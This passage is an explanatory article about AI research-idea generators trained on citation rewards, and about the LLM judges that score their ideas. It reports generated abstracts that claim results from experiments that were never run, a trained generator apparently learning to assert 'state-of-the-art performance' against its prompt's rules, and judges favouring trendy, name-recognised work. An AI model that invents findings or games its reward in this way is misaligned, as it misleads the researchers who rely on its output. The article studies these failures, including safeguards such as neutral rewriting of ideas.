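In another pair, about language models that reason about finance, the original model proposed a system that notices missing figures and asks for them. The trained generator proposed "MarketFlow", which would keep updating itself from live market data. Gemini 3 Pro praised MarketFlow's "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5 praised its "alignment with current research trends". MarketFlow would be much harder to build and test than the original model's idea, but no judge mentioned this in its summary. In the third pair, a single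 agent that learns to use new tools beat a team of cooperating agents, partly because GPT-5.2 saw a "broadly reusable mechanism" in the single-agent idea.

The reasons come from the voters, not the reward model, but the group also published some of its own judges' reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter judge compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on extracting information from text. It recognised the Gemini name and counted Google's prominence as a reason to expect more citations, and its prediction was correct. Leaving out authors' names doesn't hide their status when a product name reveals it.

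### Results of experiments nobody ran

All six abstracts report findings, such as fewer reasoning errors or higher scores than earlier systems, from studies that don't exist. The original model wrote three of them, so citation training can't be the only cause. The prompt asks for an abstract written as if for a typical academic paper, which encourages made-up findings.

Li and Jacobson had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they didn't train. Their prompt asked for a summary of the "key contribution or result", and two of the four ideas they published include invented results. One, for checking protein simulations, gives a figure of 89% agreement with expensive physical tests. The other, for AI research agents, gives a 35 to 48% reduction in the spread of invented facts.

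The evidence against training is stronger in Kale and colleagues' system. Their prompt forbade discussing evaluation or using words such as "state-of-the-art". Given a goal about detecting fake faces, the original model produced an idea with no results, but after reinforcement learning the generator's idea included a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far less labelled data. This is one of five published examples, and the claim may have come from the earlier training stage, when the generator learned to imitate ideas extracted from real papers. If some of those extracted ideas still included reported results, the generator would have learned to write them, and the reward model may have learned to score them highly.

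Gu and colleagues designed their reward to guard against this risk. A second model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, and another subtracts points when an idea presents expected outcomes as established results. Either step would also work with a citation reward.

Kale and colleagues' five examples show other changes. Three of the final generator's ideas give their systems invented names (MAViT, EMERGENCY and Dilated-DBCRNet), while none of the original model's do. Dilated-DBCRNet, a system for finding cracks in road surfaces, combines an image pyramid, an hourglass-shaped network, an adaptive filter and several standard building blocks. The group presents this combination as a sign of novelty, but it could equally be a list of popular components, and the idea includes no reason why detecting cracks would require all of them.

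Some errors remain after training. One research goal is to improve image classification through self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. The original model's idea pulls together images "from the same class", which requires labels, and the final generator's idea still refers to "labeled positives". In its commentary, the group praises the final version for its specific mechanisms and does not mention the error.

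### Which predictions hold so far

| Expected preference | Evidence in the published ideas |
|---|---|
| Crowded or rising topics | Some. Voters praised the finance idea as on trend, but the source paper or goal fixes most of the topic |
| Reusable methods and tools | Clear. Examples include a general adapter for new tools and an open-source toolbox for ultrasound imaging |
| Ease of adoption | Mixed. The exploration bonus is easy to try, but MarketFlow is not |
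| Surprising claims | No sign |
| Names and framing | Clear in Kale and colleagues' examples, weaker in Tong and colleagues', where the original model also coins names |
| Quick uptake | Indirect. GLM-5 expected the exploration bonus to spread quickly |

A dozen or so examples, picked by the groups that built the systems, can't confirm or rule out any prediction in this table. Tong and colleagues already have 400 ideas from the trained generator and 400 from the original model. They could count how often the ideas in each set include a newly coined name, a promised benchmark or a currently popular method, and measure how similar the ideas are to one another. That would test most of the predictions without any new training.

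### Nobody has carried the ideas out

As of early December 2026, none of the three groups has published a study in which researchers carry out the generated ideas, or any count of citations to work based on them. Tong and colleagues list the lack of experiments as a limitation and suggest implementing some of the ideas. They also cite a 2025 study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang that compared the results of model-generated and human ideas when people carried them out, but its ideas did not come from generators trained on citations. Li and Jacobson propose tracking which of their generated abstracts gather citations, which would first require someone to do the research and publish it.

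A quick way to test idea generators is to compare many of their proposals with later papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) did this for more than 90,000 proposals from language model agents in four areas of AI and computing. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at choosing the literature that researchers went on to cite, and only 18% at matching the ideas that researchers went on to pursue. They had most difficulty turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. If generators trained on citation counts have the same difficulty, a reward that mostly reflects how promising a direction is would improve the part that models already do better.

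A direct test with real citations would be expensive, because researchers would have to carry out ideas from both the trained generator and the original model. If the resulting papers' citations were as widely spread as in the bell-curve example used for field sizes, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in typical citations would require about 47 completed studies from each generator. Detecting a 30% increase would require about 330 from each, followed by several years of waiting for citations. Blind ratings by specialists would be much cheaper and could begin with the 400 pairs of ideas that Tong and colleagues have already generated.
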